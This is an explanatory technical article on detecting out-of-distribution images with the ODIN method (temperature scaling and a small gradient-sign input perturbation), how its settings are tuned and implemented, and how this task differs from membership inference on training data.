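# Out-of-distribution detection by input perturbation, and how it differs from detecting training-set membership

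## What it means to be in-distribution and to be in the training set

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained machine-learning model comes from the same kind of data as the model's training examples. Some methods do this by input perturbation, which means changing the input very slightly and measuring how the model's output responds. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) proposed a well-known one, ODIN, in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. Membership inference is the separate task of deciding whether a particular example was in the training set, and it can also use small perturbations. The two tasks are easy to confuse because both involve giving an input to a trained model and drawing a conclusion about the training data.

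### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function, here a neural network, that assigns an input such as an image to one of a fixed list of classes. The network receives a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels as a list of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the correct labels of the training examples.

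For each class *i* the network produces a raw score, the logit $f_i(x)$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Suppose a classifier with two classes, cat and dog, assigns a photograph logits of 3 for cat and 1 for dog. Since $e^3 \approx 20.09$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, the probabilities are 20.09/22.81 ≈ 0.88 for cat and 0.12 for dog. The larger probability is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which people usually call the classifier's confidence. The gap between the two largest logits, here 2, is the margin. With two classes, the margin alone determines the confidence. Logits of 103 and 101 would also give 0.88, and a margin of 4 would give 0.98.

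A classifier whose only classes are cat and dog always assigns them probabilities that add up to one, because it has no "neither" class. Given a photograph of an airplane, it still divides the probability between cat and dog, and may assign nearly all of it to one of them.

### Gradients and perturbations

The gradient of the confidence with respect to the input is a list with one entry for each input value. Each entry gives how fast the confidence changes as that value increases slightly, and a negative entry means the confidence falls. Software computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network. Training uses the same procedure but takes the gradient with respect to the weights while the image stays fixed.

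An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that somebody has chosen so as to make the model err. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step recipe for it, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Here *J* is the loss for the correct label *y*, and ε is the perturbation size. The method keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every input value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε. It is fast, but as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, it does not look for the smallest perturbation that would change the model's answer.

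Such tiny changes matter because their effects add up across inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues calculate that, in a linear model with *n* inputs and weights of average magnitude *m*, the step shifts the score by ε*mn*, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε. Suppose the cat-minus-dog margin is linear in the photograph's 3,072 values, with weights of magnitude 0.5, and let ε be 0.002 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, about half the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Raising one value by this amount changes the confidence by roughly 0.0001. Moving all of them in the harmful direction lowers the margin by 0.002 × 0.5 × 3,072 ≈ 3.1, from 2 to −1.1, and the classifier labels the cat a dog with confidence 0.75. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, typically shifting the margin by only about 0.06.

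Moving every value the opposite way raises the margin in the example to 5.1 and the confidence in "cat" to 0.99. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes both kinds of step. Adding the signed gradient of the loss for the true label moves the input away from that label, and subtracting the signed gradient of the loss for a chosen label moves the input towards it. When the chosen label is the one the classifier already predicts, the step raises the classifier's confidence in it. ODIN uses this version, which has the advantage of not requiring the true label.

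### Two questions about one photograph

Let *P* be the distribution that the training data comes from. It can be sampled indefinitely, and some kinds of example are more probable than others. The training set *D* is a finite list of examples sampled from *P*. For the cat-and-dog classifier, *P* might be the photographs that people take of their pets, and *D* the 20,000 that a developer collected. An input from *P* is in-distribution (ID), whether or not it is in *D*. An ID input need not be typical of *P*. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore separate OOD detection from outlier detection, because an outlier may come from a sparse region of the training distribution even when the distribution hasn't changed.

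Liang and colleagues define the OOD problem using a second distribution, *Q*. Each test image comes from *P* or *Q*, and the detector has to use the image and the network to infer which one. In a deployed system, nobody knows *Q* beforehand.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes membership inference as a game between a challenger and an adversary. The challenger samples *D* from *P*, trains a model on it, and tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a member, which is an example from *D*, or a non-member, which is a fresh example from *P* that is not in *D*. The adversary receives the example with its label, may query the model and sample further from *P*, and must decide whether the example is a member. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) uses nearly the same game, but draws the fresh example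 from all of *P*, without excluding *D*, so that the example alone carries no information about the coin toss and any advantage must come through the model. With realistic data, a fresh draw is very unlikely to repeat a training example, so the two versions rarely differ.

Suppose someone photographs a cat today and gives the picture to a classifier trained last year. The picture comes from *P* but is not in *D*, so it is in-distribution and a non-member. A cat photograph from the training set is in-distribution and a member, and a photograph of an airplane is neither. A perfect OOD detector would label both cat photographs in-distribution, so its output cannot identify which one is in the training set.

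Only a trace of training on a specific example can distinguish it from a new example drawn from the same distribution, *P*. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, observe that models often behave differently on their training inputs than on new ones. A common cause is overfitting, which Yeom and colleagues define as a large gap between the expected loss on new examples from *P* and on the training set. As Shokri and colleagues stress, members also belong to the wider population, so the measure should be how much more the model reveals about them than about anyone else in that population.

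### Who needs the answers

Developers commonly assume that the data a model receives in use will follow the training distribution. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call this the closed-set assumption. OOD detection is for people who run systems where that assumption may fail. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, write for engineers who must argue that a vehicle or robot is safe within stated operating conditions, and who need an alarm when it leaves them. Their examples include a car built for the European market that encounters a Chinese traffic sign, and a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night.

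In the night-time case, the labels remain valid and the classifier might still get them right. Researchers call this covariate shift. A sign outside the classifier's list of classes is a semantic shift. The classifier can't give a correct answer, so the system should reject the input or hand it to a person. OOD inputs also vary in how far they lie from the training data. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, such as a wolf shown to a cat-and-dog classifier, while far-OOD inputs are clearly different from it.

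Membership matters to people with an interest in the data. Shokri and colleagues point out that if a hospital trained a model on the records of patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training set can reveal that the person has the disease. Model developers run membership inference on their own models as a privacy audit, and Carlini and colleagues describe it as by far the most common audit technique. A photographer who suspects that a company trained on her pictures without permission also needs to know about membership. Learning that her pictures are in-distribution would not help her, because that could be true even if the company had trained only on similar photographs by other people.

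### The softmax baseline and its metrics

The simplest OOD detector scores an input by its maximum softmax probability (MSP), without perturbing it. It accepts the input as in-distribution if the score is above a threshold and rejects it otherwise. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) describe this method in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and later work, including ODIN, measures its gains against it.

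With ID inputs as the positives, a detector's true positive rate (TPR) at a given threshold is the share of ID inputs it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of OOD inputs it accepts. Suppose four ID images score 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.60, and four OOD images score 0.95, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.50. A threshold just below 0.90 gives a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 25%. Lowering it to just below 0.60 raises the TPR to 100% and the FPR to 50%. Papers often report the FPR at the threshold where the TPR is 95%.

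The AUROC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative. In the example, the ID image has the higher score in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 81%. Chance performance gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

In membership inference, the positives are members, and AUROC can be misleading because it is an average. Carlini and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and does no better than chance on the rest. Its AUROC is barely above the 50% expected from random guessing, even though the attack completely breaches the privacy of the people it identifies. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%.

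### The image datasets and what the baseline achieves on them

Most of the experiments use a few public collections of small images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of a collection of 80 million tiny images, as Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection, and its figures below come from Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*. SVHN consists of digits cropped from street-level photographs of house numbers, and its counts come from the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library.

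| Dataset | Images | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, animals and vehicles | 10, including cat and dog | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32, animals, plants, people, objects and scenes | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64, varied photographs | 200 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| SVHN | 32 × 32, house-number digits | 10 | 73,257 | 26,032 |

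A typical OOD experiment trains a classifier on one dataset and tests whether a detector can separate that dataset's test images from the images of another. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is a near-OOD test because its wolves and leopards resemble CIFAR-10's dogs and cats, while SVHN is a far-OOD test. TinyImageNet images are too large for a CIFAR network, so Liang and colleagues either crop a random 32 × 32 patch or shrink the whole image. The ID images in these experiments come from the test set, so none of them are in the training set. For membership experiments, Carlini and colleagues train on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and hold out another 25,000 as non-members, so both groups come from the same distribution.

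Hendrycks and Gimpel used a CIFAR-10 classifier to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes, with an AUROC of 95%. Their classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% in its predictions on random noise. That confidence was misplaced, but the AUROC was still 90% because real digits tended to score higher. The baseline depends on this ranking, so the confidence values don't have to be accurate. The ranking was weaker when the new data resembled the in-distribution data. For a model that tags parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC against weblog text was 61%.

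A detector can also have a high AUROC and still accept many OOD images. When Liang and colleagues tested the baseline on a CIFAR-10 network, with TinyImageNet crops as the OOD images, the AUROC was 95.3%, but at 95% TPR it accepted 34.7% of the crops. With a CIFAR-100 network, the AUROC was 83.0% and it accepted 67.8%.

Li and colleagues find that MSP is still highly competitive with newer scores, but they attribute its errors to the fact that it measures how uncertain the classifier is about which of its known labels to assign. A classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs can have low confidence on a blurred photograph that could be either, even though the photograph is in-distribution. It can also have high confidence on an out-of-distribution image, such as an airplane that happens to share whatever features separate cats from dogs.

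## Computing and tuning the ODIN score

ODIN keeps the maximum softmax probability as its score but computes it differently. It divides the logits by a large temperature *T* before the softmax and moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence. Neither change alters the network's weights. In the test that Liang and colleagues cite in their abstract, which used a CIFAR-10 network and TinyImageNet crops, the two changes together cut the false positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3% at a 95% true positive rate.

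### The procedure

For an image *x* and a network with *N* classes, the procedure has six steps.

1. Run *x* through the network. This forward pass gives the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_N(x)$, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction, $\hat y$.
2. Divide every logit by *T* and apply the softmax:
$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$
3. Run a backward pass to get the gradient of $\log S_{\hat y}(x;T)$ with respect to the image.
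4. Move every input value by ε, using only the sign of its gradient entry:
$$\tilde x = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(-\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\big)$$
5. Run $\tilde x$ through the network, divide the new logits by the same *T* and apply the softmax again. The largest probability is the ODIN score.
6. Accept the image as in-distribution if the score is above a threshold δ, and reject it otherwise.

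Setting *T* = 1 and ε = 0 gives back the MSP baseline.

The two minus signs in step 4 cancel. Since sign(−*a*) = −sign(*a*), the formula is the same as

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\big)$$

and every input value moves in whichever direction raises the probability of the top class. The longer form follows the way software does the calculation. The quantity $-\log S_{\hat y}$ is the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, with the predicted class in place of the correct label. Any training library can compute its gradient, and ODIN subtracts the sign of that gradient. An implementer who copies only one of ODIN's minus signs gets a step that lowers the top-class score of every image.

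ODIN uses the perturbed image only for detection. Once the detector accepts an image, the system can use the prediction from the first forward pass, so ODIN does not change the labels of accepted images.

ODIN needs no retraining and no access to the training set, but it does need the network's weights, because the backward pass runs through them. A commercial service that returns only class probabilities does not allow a backward pass. A user could estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time, but that would take at least 3,072 extra queries for a 32 × 32 colour image. ODIN needs two forward passes and one backward pass per image, while MSP needs only one forward pass. A deployed system also has to keep the intermediate results that the backward pass uses. Many systems switch this off to save memory. In pytorch-ood, a current library of OOD detectors, the ODIN code (*Source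 code for pytorch_ood.detector.odin*) issues a warning and switches it back on.

Setting the threshold requires only ID images. To get a TPR of 95%, the developer computes the ODIN scores of some held-out ID images and sets δ at the value that 95% of them exceed. Changing *T* or ε shifts all the scores, so δ must then be set again. The network tends to misclassify more of the ID images that fall below the threshold than of those above it. When Liang and colleagues set the threshold at a TPR of 80%, a DenseNet, one of the two network designs in their main experiments, correctly classified up to 98.5% of the accepted ID images but only about 82% of the rejected ones.

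### What a high temperature does

Let $\Delta_i = f_{\hat y}(x) - f_i(x)$ be the gap between the top logit and the logit of another class *i*. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the top class's term gives

$$S_{\hat y}(x;T) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \neq \hat y} e^{-\Delta_i/T}}$$

At *T* = 1 the exponential falls so quickly that the smallest gap usually contributes most of the sum, which makes the score roughly a measure of the margin. At a high temperature, every gap has about the same weight.

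Suppose a classifier has three classes: cat, dog and truck. An ID photograph of a cat gets logits of 10, 4 and 1, so its gaps are 6 and 9. An OOD image gets logits of 10, 3 and 3, so its gaps are both 7. These numbers, and the gradient norms further on, are illustrative and do not come from a real network. At *T* = 1 the scores are

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-6}+e^{-9}} \approx 0.9974 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{1+2e^{-7}} \approx 0.9982$$

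MSP wrongly ranks the OOD image above the cat photograph, because cats look somewhat like dogs, which makes the cat photograph's margin smaller. At *T* = 1,000, the cat photograph scores 0.33500 and the OOD image scores 0.33489. This order is correct and matches the order of the summed gaps, 15 and 14. For this pair, the order changes at a temperature of about 2.1, so a *T* much lower than 1,000 would also have been enough.

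Liang and colleagues derive the general result from a Taylor expansion. When *T* is large compared with the gaps, $e^{-\Delta_i/T}$ is approximately $1 - \Delta_i/T + \Delta_i^2/2T^2$. Let $U_1$ be the average of the *N* − 1 gaps and $U_2$ the average of their squares. Substituting the expansion into the score gives

$$S_{\hat y}(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{N - \frac{N-1}{T}\left(U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T}\right)}$$

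A larger $U_1$ raises the score and a larger $U_2$ lowers it. In the ODIN paper's experiments with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, $U_1$ tended to be larger on CIFAR-10 images than on OOD images, which helps detection. But among images with similar $U_1$, the CIFAR-10 images also tended to have a larger $U_2$, which hurts detection. Raising *T* shrinks the $U_2$ term relative to $U_1$, and at a high enough temperature $U_1$ alone determines how images rank by score.

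Since $U_2$ equals $U_1^2$ plus the variance of the gaps, a larger $U_2$ at the same $U_1$ means that the gaps are more uneven. In the ODIN paper's example, a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog, the logit for "cat" is close to the top and the logits for vehicles are far below it. The paper's suggested explanation is that some classes in the training data share features and others do not. For a TinyImageNet crop, the network had one large logit and the rest were close together. The invented cat photograph, like the dog, has uneven gaps, 6 and 9 compared with 7 and 7.

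In tests without perturbation (ε = 0), raising the temperature *T* to about 100 improved detection, and raising it further made little difference. Liang and colleagues also prove that, in this setting, the detection error approaches a constant as *T* goes to infinity, and that for given ID and OOD distributions this constant depends only on $U_1$.

One could therefore drop the softmax and score images by $U_1$ directly. A different team, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), does this in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* with a score called LogitGap, which has the same formula as $U_1$. They argue that for *N* classes, LogitGap accepts no more OOD images than the softmax score once the temperature *T* exceeds 2(*N* − 1), and that its advantage grows as *T* rises further. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the earlier proof. As *T* increases, the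 softmax score ranks images more and more as $U_1$ does, so the two error rates should converge.

Rounding can still make the softmax version worse. With ten classes and *T* = 1,000, all scores lie slightly above 0.1, where 16-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00006 apart. At that precision, two images whose summed gaps differ by several units can receive the same score.

Averaging over all classes may also not be the best choice when there are many. Liang, Hou and colleagues found that the lowest logits overlap heavily between ID and OOD images and mostly add noise. Their standard method uses only the top 20% of classes, and in one experiment with 100 classes, anything from 20% to 50% worked about equally well. ODIN at a high temperature has no such cut-off, so the gap between the highest logit and that of a clearly irrelevant class counts as much as the gap between the two highest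 logits.

### What the perturbation adds

Temperature scaling uses only the logits of the original image. The step in ODIN brings in another quantity, which is how strongly the score responds to a change in the image. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\log S_{\hat y}(\tilde x;T) \approx \log S_{\hat y}(x;T) + \varepsilon\,\big\|\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\big\|_1$$

The 1-norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. It appears because every input value moves by ε in the direction of its own gradient entry, which to first order adds ε times the absolute value of that entry to the score. The second forward pass includes the total increase without computing the norm explicitly.

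At a high temperature, the log score is approximately a constant plus the summed gap divided by *NT*, so the step increases the summed gap by about ε times the 1-norm of its gradient. Suppose this norm is 5,000 for the cat photograph and 2,500 for the OOD image. For a 32 × 32 colour image, a norm of 5,000 means that the average gradient entry is about 1.6 in size. With ε = 0.0012, the step increases the cat's summed gap by 6, from 15 to 21, and the OOD image's by 3, from 14 to 17, so the difference grows from 1 to 4.

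If the two norms were swapped, the sums would be 18 and 20, and the step would reverse the correct order. So whether the perturbation helps depends on which images have larger gradients in a real network.

Liang and colleagues measured this on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. At *T* = 1,000, the 1-norm of the gradient of the log score tended to be larger on CIFAR-10 images than on images from most of the OOD datasets. When they compared ID and OOD images with the same softmax score, the average norm was still larger for the ID images, both at *T* = 1,000 and at *T* = 1. This comparison matters because a norm that depended only on the score would give the detector no new information. On average, an ID image and an OOD image with the same softmax score will have different scores after the perturbation.

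ID images have larger gradients on average, but some OOD images have larger gradients than some ID images. The paper does not explain this average difference, but says that understanding it better could lead to further insights.

The temperature also affects the direction of the step. The gradient of the log score is a weighted sum of the gradients of the gaps:

$$\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i \neq \hat y} S_i(x;T)\,\nabla_x \Delta_i$$

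The factor 1/*T* does not affect the step, because ODIN keeps only the signs of the gradient, but the weights $S_i$ do. For the cat photograph at *T* = 1, the gap to "dog" has about 20 times the weight of the gap to "truck", so the step mostly increases the margin. At *T* = 1,000 the two weights are nearly equal, and the step increases the summed gap, which is also what the score measures at that temperature. In the ODIN paper's experiments on CIFAR-10 networks, the perturbation could also help at *T* = 1, but combining it with a high temperature gave better performance overall.

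A very large ε makes detection worse, which Liang and colleagues attribute to the higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion. The gradient describes how the score changes very close to the original image, so after a long step the score may have risen by much more or much less than predicted. The increase then no longer tracks the gradient norm, which separates ID from OOD images.

Too large a step can worsen detection even where the linear approximation is exact, because increasing ε gives the gradient norm more influence over the ranking relative to the original gaps. Suppose an ID image has a summed gap of 12 and a norm of 2,000, and an OOD image has a summed gap of 10 and a norm of 3,000. The ID image scores higher when ε is below 0.002, but the OOD image scores higher when ε is above it. The best ε depends on how many pairs of images are like this one and how many are like the earlier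 pair, so it has to be tuned.

### Choosing T and ε

Liang and colleagues chose *T* from ten values (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000) and ε from 21 evenly spaced values between 0 and 0.004. For each OOD dataset, they set aside 1,000 images, picked the *T* and ε that gave the lowest FPR at 95% TPR on those images, and tested on the rest. They also varied the number of tuning images from 200 to 2,000 and found that the FPR tended to stabilise above 1,000 images.

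The table shows the reported values of ε for two network designs, DenseNet and Wide ResNet. LSUN and iSUN are collections of scene photographs. The noise images consist of random pixel values.

| OOD images | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 0.0014 | 0.0020 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 0.0014 | 0.0022 | 0.0011 | 0.0024 |
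| LSUN, cropped | 0 | 0.0038 | 0 | 0.0038 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.0014 | 0.0018 | 0.0006 | 0.0026 |
| iSUN | 0.0014 | 0.0020 | 0.0008 | 0.0026 |
| Uniform noise | 0.0014 | 0.0024 | 0.0014 | 0.0032 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0014 | 0.0028 | 0.0014 | 0.0032 |

The best temperature was 1,000 in every case except the two kinds of noise with the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, where it was 1. The best ε varied much more. For the LSUN crops it was zero with both CIFAR-10 networks, so no perturbation in the grid improved detection. With both CIFAR-100 networks it was 0.0038, almost the top of the grid, so the true optimum may have been higher. The notes in *ODIN*, Liang's code repository, recommend 0.0048 for the CIFAR-100 Wide ResNet on these images. Some of the Wide ResNet values in the table, such as 0.0005 and 0.0011, are not on the grid that the paper describes either, so the search must have been finer in those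 cases than the paper states.

In another experiment, a near-OOD test, networks were trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes, and the other 20 served as OOD data. The best temperature was 1 and the best ε was 0.0002 or less. With these settings ODIN is almost identical to MSP, and its results were only slightly better.

The tuning images are separate from the test images, so the detector has not been fitted to the particular images in the test. But both sets come from the same OOD dataset, so the developer has seen 1,000 examples of the kind of input the detector will face. A developer who deploys the system usually has no such examples. The reported results also come from a detector tuned separately for each OOD dataset, while a deployed system has to use one setting for all inputs. A consistent advantage over MSP is also less surprising because the grid includes MSP's settings, *T* = 1 and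 ε = 0, so tuned ODIN can never do worse than MSP on the tuning images.

*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) points out that ODIN's tuning procedure produces one value of ε for each OOD dataset in the benchmark, and that settings tuned on one dataset might not carry over to another. It proposes choosing ε from ID images alone. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) argues that an evaluation with only two datasets, one for inliers and one for outliers, can give optimistic results. It adds a third dataset so that the test outliers differ from those used to set up the detector.

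Liang and colleagues anticipate this worry and write that the choice of tuning images "appears to be unimportant". To test this, they tuned the two CIFAR-10 networks on each OOD dataset in turn and tested them on all the others. With the DenseNet, six of the seven tuning sets gave the same results. For resized TinyImageNet images, the FPR was 7.5% with any of the six, including the two kinds of random noise, which anyone can generate.

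Tuning on LSUN crops was the exception, raising the FPR on resized TinyImageNet images from 7.5% to 14.9% and on iSUN from 6.3% to 12.6%. The FPR on LSUN crops was 8.1% after tuning on other LSUN crops and 13.8% after tuning on anything else. With the Wide ResNet, the FPR on resized TinyImageNet images ranged from 25.5% to 32.9% depending on the tuning set. All of these rates are well below the baseline's, which on resized TinyImageNet was 40.7% for the DenseNet and 45.6% for the Wide ResNet. The experiment supports the claim that ODIN can beat MSP on these datasets without matched tuning data, but the choice of tuning set could still double the FPR.

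The agreement among the six tuning sets is also weaker evidence than it seems. They gave the same results because the search chose the same setting, *T* = 1,000 and ε = 0.0014, for all six. The authors did not repeat the experiment with CIFAR-100 networks, for which the search gave different settings. With the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, tuning on noise gives *T* = 1, while tuning on photographs gives *T* = 1,000.

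*No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), a comparison of OOD detectors across datasets, found ODIN to be more sensitive than earlier tests had, because the best ε also depended on the amount of training data. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, SVHN as the OOD data and *T* = 1,000, the best ε for a network trained on the full training set performed very poorly for one trained on 10% of it, and vice versa. The paper concludes that an arbitrary ε above zero can make ODIN worse than MSP. A developer who retrains a network on more data would therefore have to tune ε again, even if the classes and the expected OOD inputs stay the same.

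The code in the *ODIN* repository defaults to *T* = 1,000 and ε = 0.0014. Liang and colleagues selected these values for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet on most OOD datasets, but according to the figures in their paper, other values work better for both CIFAR-100 networks.

### How the code scales ε

A value such as 0.0014 means little without its units. Image networks usually take normalised inputs. The software scales each brightness value to between 0 and 1, subtracts the average for its colour channel, and divides by the channel's standard deviation. For the CIFAR images in Liang's code, the standard deviations for red, green and blue are 63.0/255, 62.1/255 and 66.7/255, or about 0.247, 0.244 and 0.262.

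The backward pass gives the gradient with respect to the normalised values. Liang's code reduces each entry to +1 or −1, divides it by the standard deviation of its channel, multiplies it by ε and subtracts the result from the normalised image. Undoing the normalisation multiplies by the same standard deviation, so each brightness value changes by exactly ε on the 0-to-1 scale. With ε = 0.0014, the red values change by 0.0014/0.247 ≈ 0.0057 in normalised units. Applying 0.0014 directly to the normalised image, without the division, gives a step about a quarter of the intended size.

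A change of 0.0014 is about a third of one brightness level in an 8-bit image file, so saving the perturbed image in that format would erase the perturbation by rounding every value back to the original. The image therefore has to stay in floating-point form between steps 4 and 5. The code also does not clip the result, so a fully black or white pixel can move slightly outside the normal range.

Several other details of the code are specific to the original experiments. It skips the first 1,000 images of each dataset, the same number that the authors set aside for tuning. At *T* = 1,000, it searches for the threshold only between 0.1 and 0.12 for CIFAR-10 and between 0.01 and 0.0104 for CIFAR-100. These ranges are narrow because the scores at that temperature lie close to 1/*N*. At *T* = 1, the same ranges would miss most of the scores.

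Current libraries differ from the original in ways that matter more. pytorch-ood uses ε = 0.05 by default and divides by the standard deviations only if the user supplies them. The step is about 36 times as large as 0.0014 with CIFAR's standard deviations, and still about nine times as large without them. The library also omits the temperature in the second forward pass, so its final score is the ordinary MSP of the perturbed image and no longer follows the average gap. Its default loss function expects log-probabilities, but the code passes it the network's outputs divided by *T*. If those outputs are logits, the step is chosen to raise the top logit regardless of how the others change.

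The `detectors` library sets the temperature to 1,000 and ε to 0 by default, so it applies temperature scaling but no perturbation unless the user changes ε. Its suggested search range for ε, from 0 to 0.005, is close to the one in the ODIN paper. The two libraries' default versions of ODIN therefore differ from each other, and neither uses the settings behind the published results.

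## Choosing among related perturbation methods

ODIN needs access to gradients, and its published settings were chosen using OOD images that a developer rarely has. Later methods also perturb an input and measure the response, but they differ in the direction of the step, what they measure and how much model access they need. Some also change how the classifier is trained.

### Choosing ε from in-distribution images

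Hsu and colleagues keep ODIN's step but choose its size using ID images alone. They perturb a held-out set *V* of ID images and pick the ε that gives the highest total score:

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_\varepsilon \sum_{x \in V} S(\tilde x_\varepsilon)$$

The images in *V* need no labels. The total can rise at first and then fall once the steps become too long. The search tries six values of ε, doubling from 0.0025 to 0.08. Because this coarse grid can overshoot, Hsu and colleagues suggest halving the chosen value. The developer then uses this single ε for all inputs.

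The rule relies on the ODIN paper's finding that the step tends to raise ID scores more than OOD scores. It includes no check that this holds for the network in question, so an ε that raised both by the same amount would look just as good. The grid also omits zero, so the search cannot select no perturbation, even if the network would do better without it.

With *T* = 1,000 and an ε chosen in this way, a CIFAR-10 DenseNet accepted 48.1% of resized TinyImageNet images at 95% TPR, while ODIN tuned on such images accepted only 7.6%. With CIFAR-100, the tuned version did worse, accepting 57.4% compared with 40.6% for the ID-only choice. Tuning on matching OOD images should not normally make a detector worse. Hsu and colleagues took the tuned figures from another team's paper, which used the same network design, so differences between the trained networks may explain part of both gaps.

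### Changing how the classifier is trained

A developer who can retrain the classifier has more options. Generalized ODIN, the method of Hsu and colleagues, starts from the fact that a softmax probability assumes that the input is in-distribution. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$p(y \mid \text{ID}, x) = \frac{p(y, \text{ID} \mid x)}{p(\text{ID} \mid x)}$$

Suppose a photograph of an airplane has a 0.1 probability of being in-distribution and a 0.09 probability of being both in-distribution and a cat. The classifier's confidence in "cat" is then 0.09/0.1 = 0.9, although both underlying probabilities are low.

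Generalized ODIN gives the network a matching structure by computing each logit as a quotient, $f_i(x) = h_i(x)/g(x)$. The divisor *g* comes from a small extra layer and lies between 0 and 1. In DeConf-C, the most robust version, $h_i$ is the cosine similarity between the image's features and a learned vector for class *i*. Training uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss and only ID images. To fit an image, the network can raise *h* for the correct class or shrink *g*, which magnifies all the logits. Hsu and colleagues expect typical images to reach a high *h* easily and unusual ones to get a small *g* instead. At test time they discard the quotient and use the largest $h_i$ as the OOD score, usually after perturbing the image, as in ODIN, to raise that score.

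Suppose a typical cat photograph has *h* values of 0.9 and 0.1 and a *g* of 0.1. Its logits are 9 and 1, and its confidence is 0.9997. An odd image with *h* values of 0.3 and 0 and a *g* of 0.03 has logits of 10 and 0 and an even higher confidence of 0.99995. MSP therefore ranks the odd image above the cat, while the largest *h* ranks the cat higher, 0.9 to 0.3. The loss does not force *h* and *g* to behave like this, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the structure encourages but does not guarantee the separation.

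DeConf-C with the input step worked well on the standard benchmarks. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and resized TinyImageNet images as the out-of-distribution data, it had an FPR of 6.7% at 95% TPR, compared with 77.7% for MSP on an ordinary network. However, the method reduced a ResNet-34's classification accuracy from 78.5% to 75.8% on CIFAR-100, though by only about 0.1 points on CIFAR-10.

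A harder test used DomainNet, a collection of larger images in several styles. Hsu and colleagues trained on photographs of about half of its 345 classes. When the OOD images were photographs of the other classes, DeConf-C had an AUROC of 69.8%, below the 75.1% of plain MSP. When they were quick line drawings of the *known* classes, DeConf-C reached 96.9% and MSP 78.8%. The method was much better at detecting a change of style than a new class. The photographs are the more relevant test for someone who needs to reject objects outside the label list, and the extra training did not help on that test.

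Jevnisek and Avidan (2022), in *Learning ODIN*, leave the structure of the classifier alone and add a term to its loss. Their Gradient Quotient (GQ) loss is meant to widen the difference in gradient size between ID and OOD images that ODIN relies on. For an image with the correct label *y*, the full loss is

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda\,\frac{\|\nabla_x S_y\|_1}{\sum_{j \neq y}\|\nabla_x S_j\|_1}$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy and the $S_i$ are the softmax probabilities. After training, the developer runs ODIN on the network as usual.

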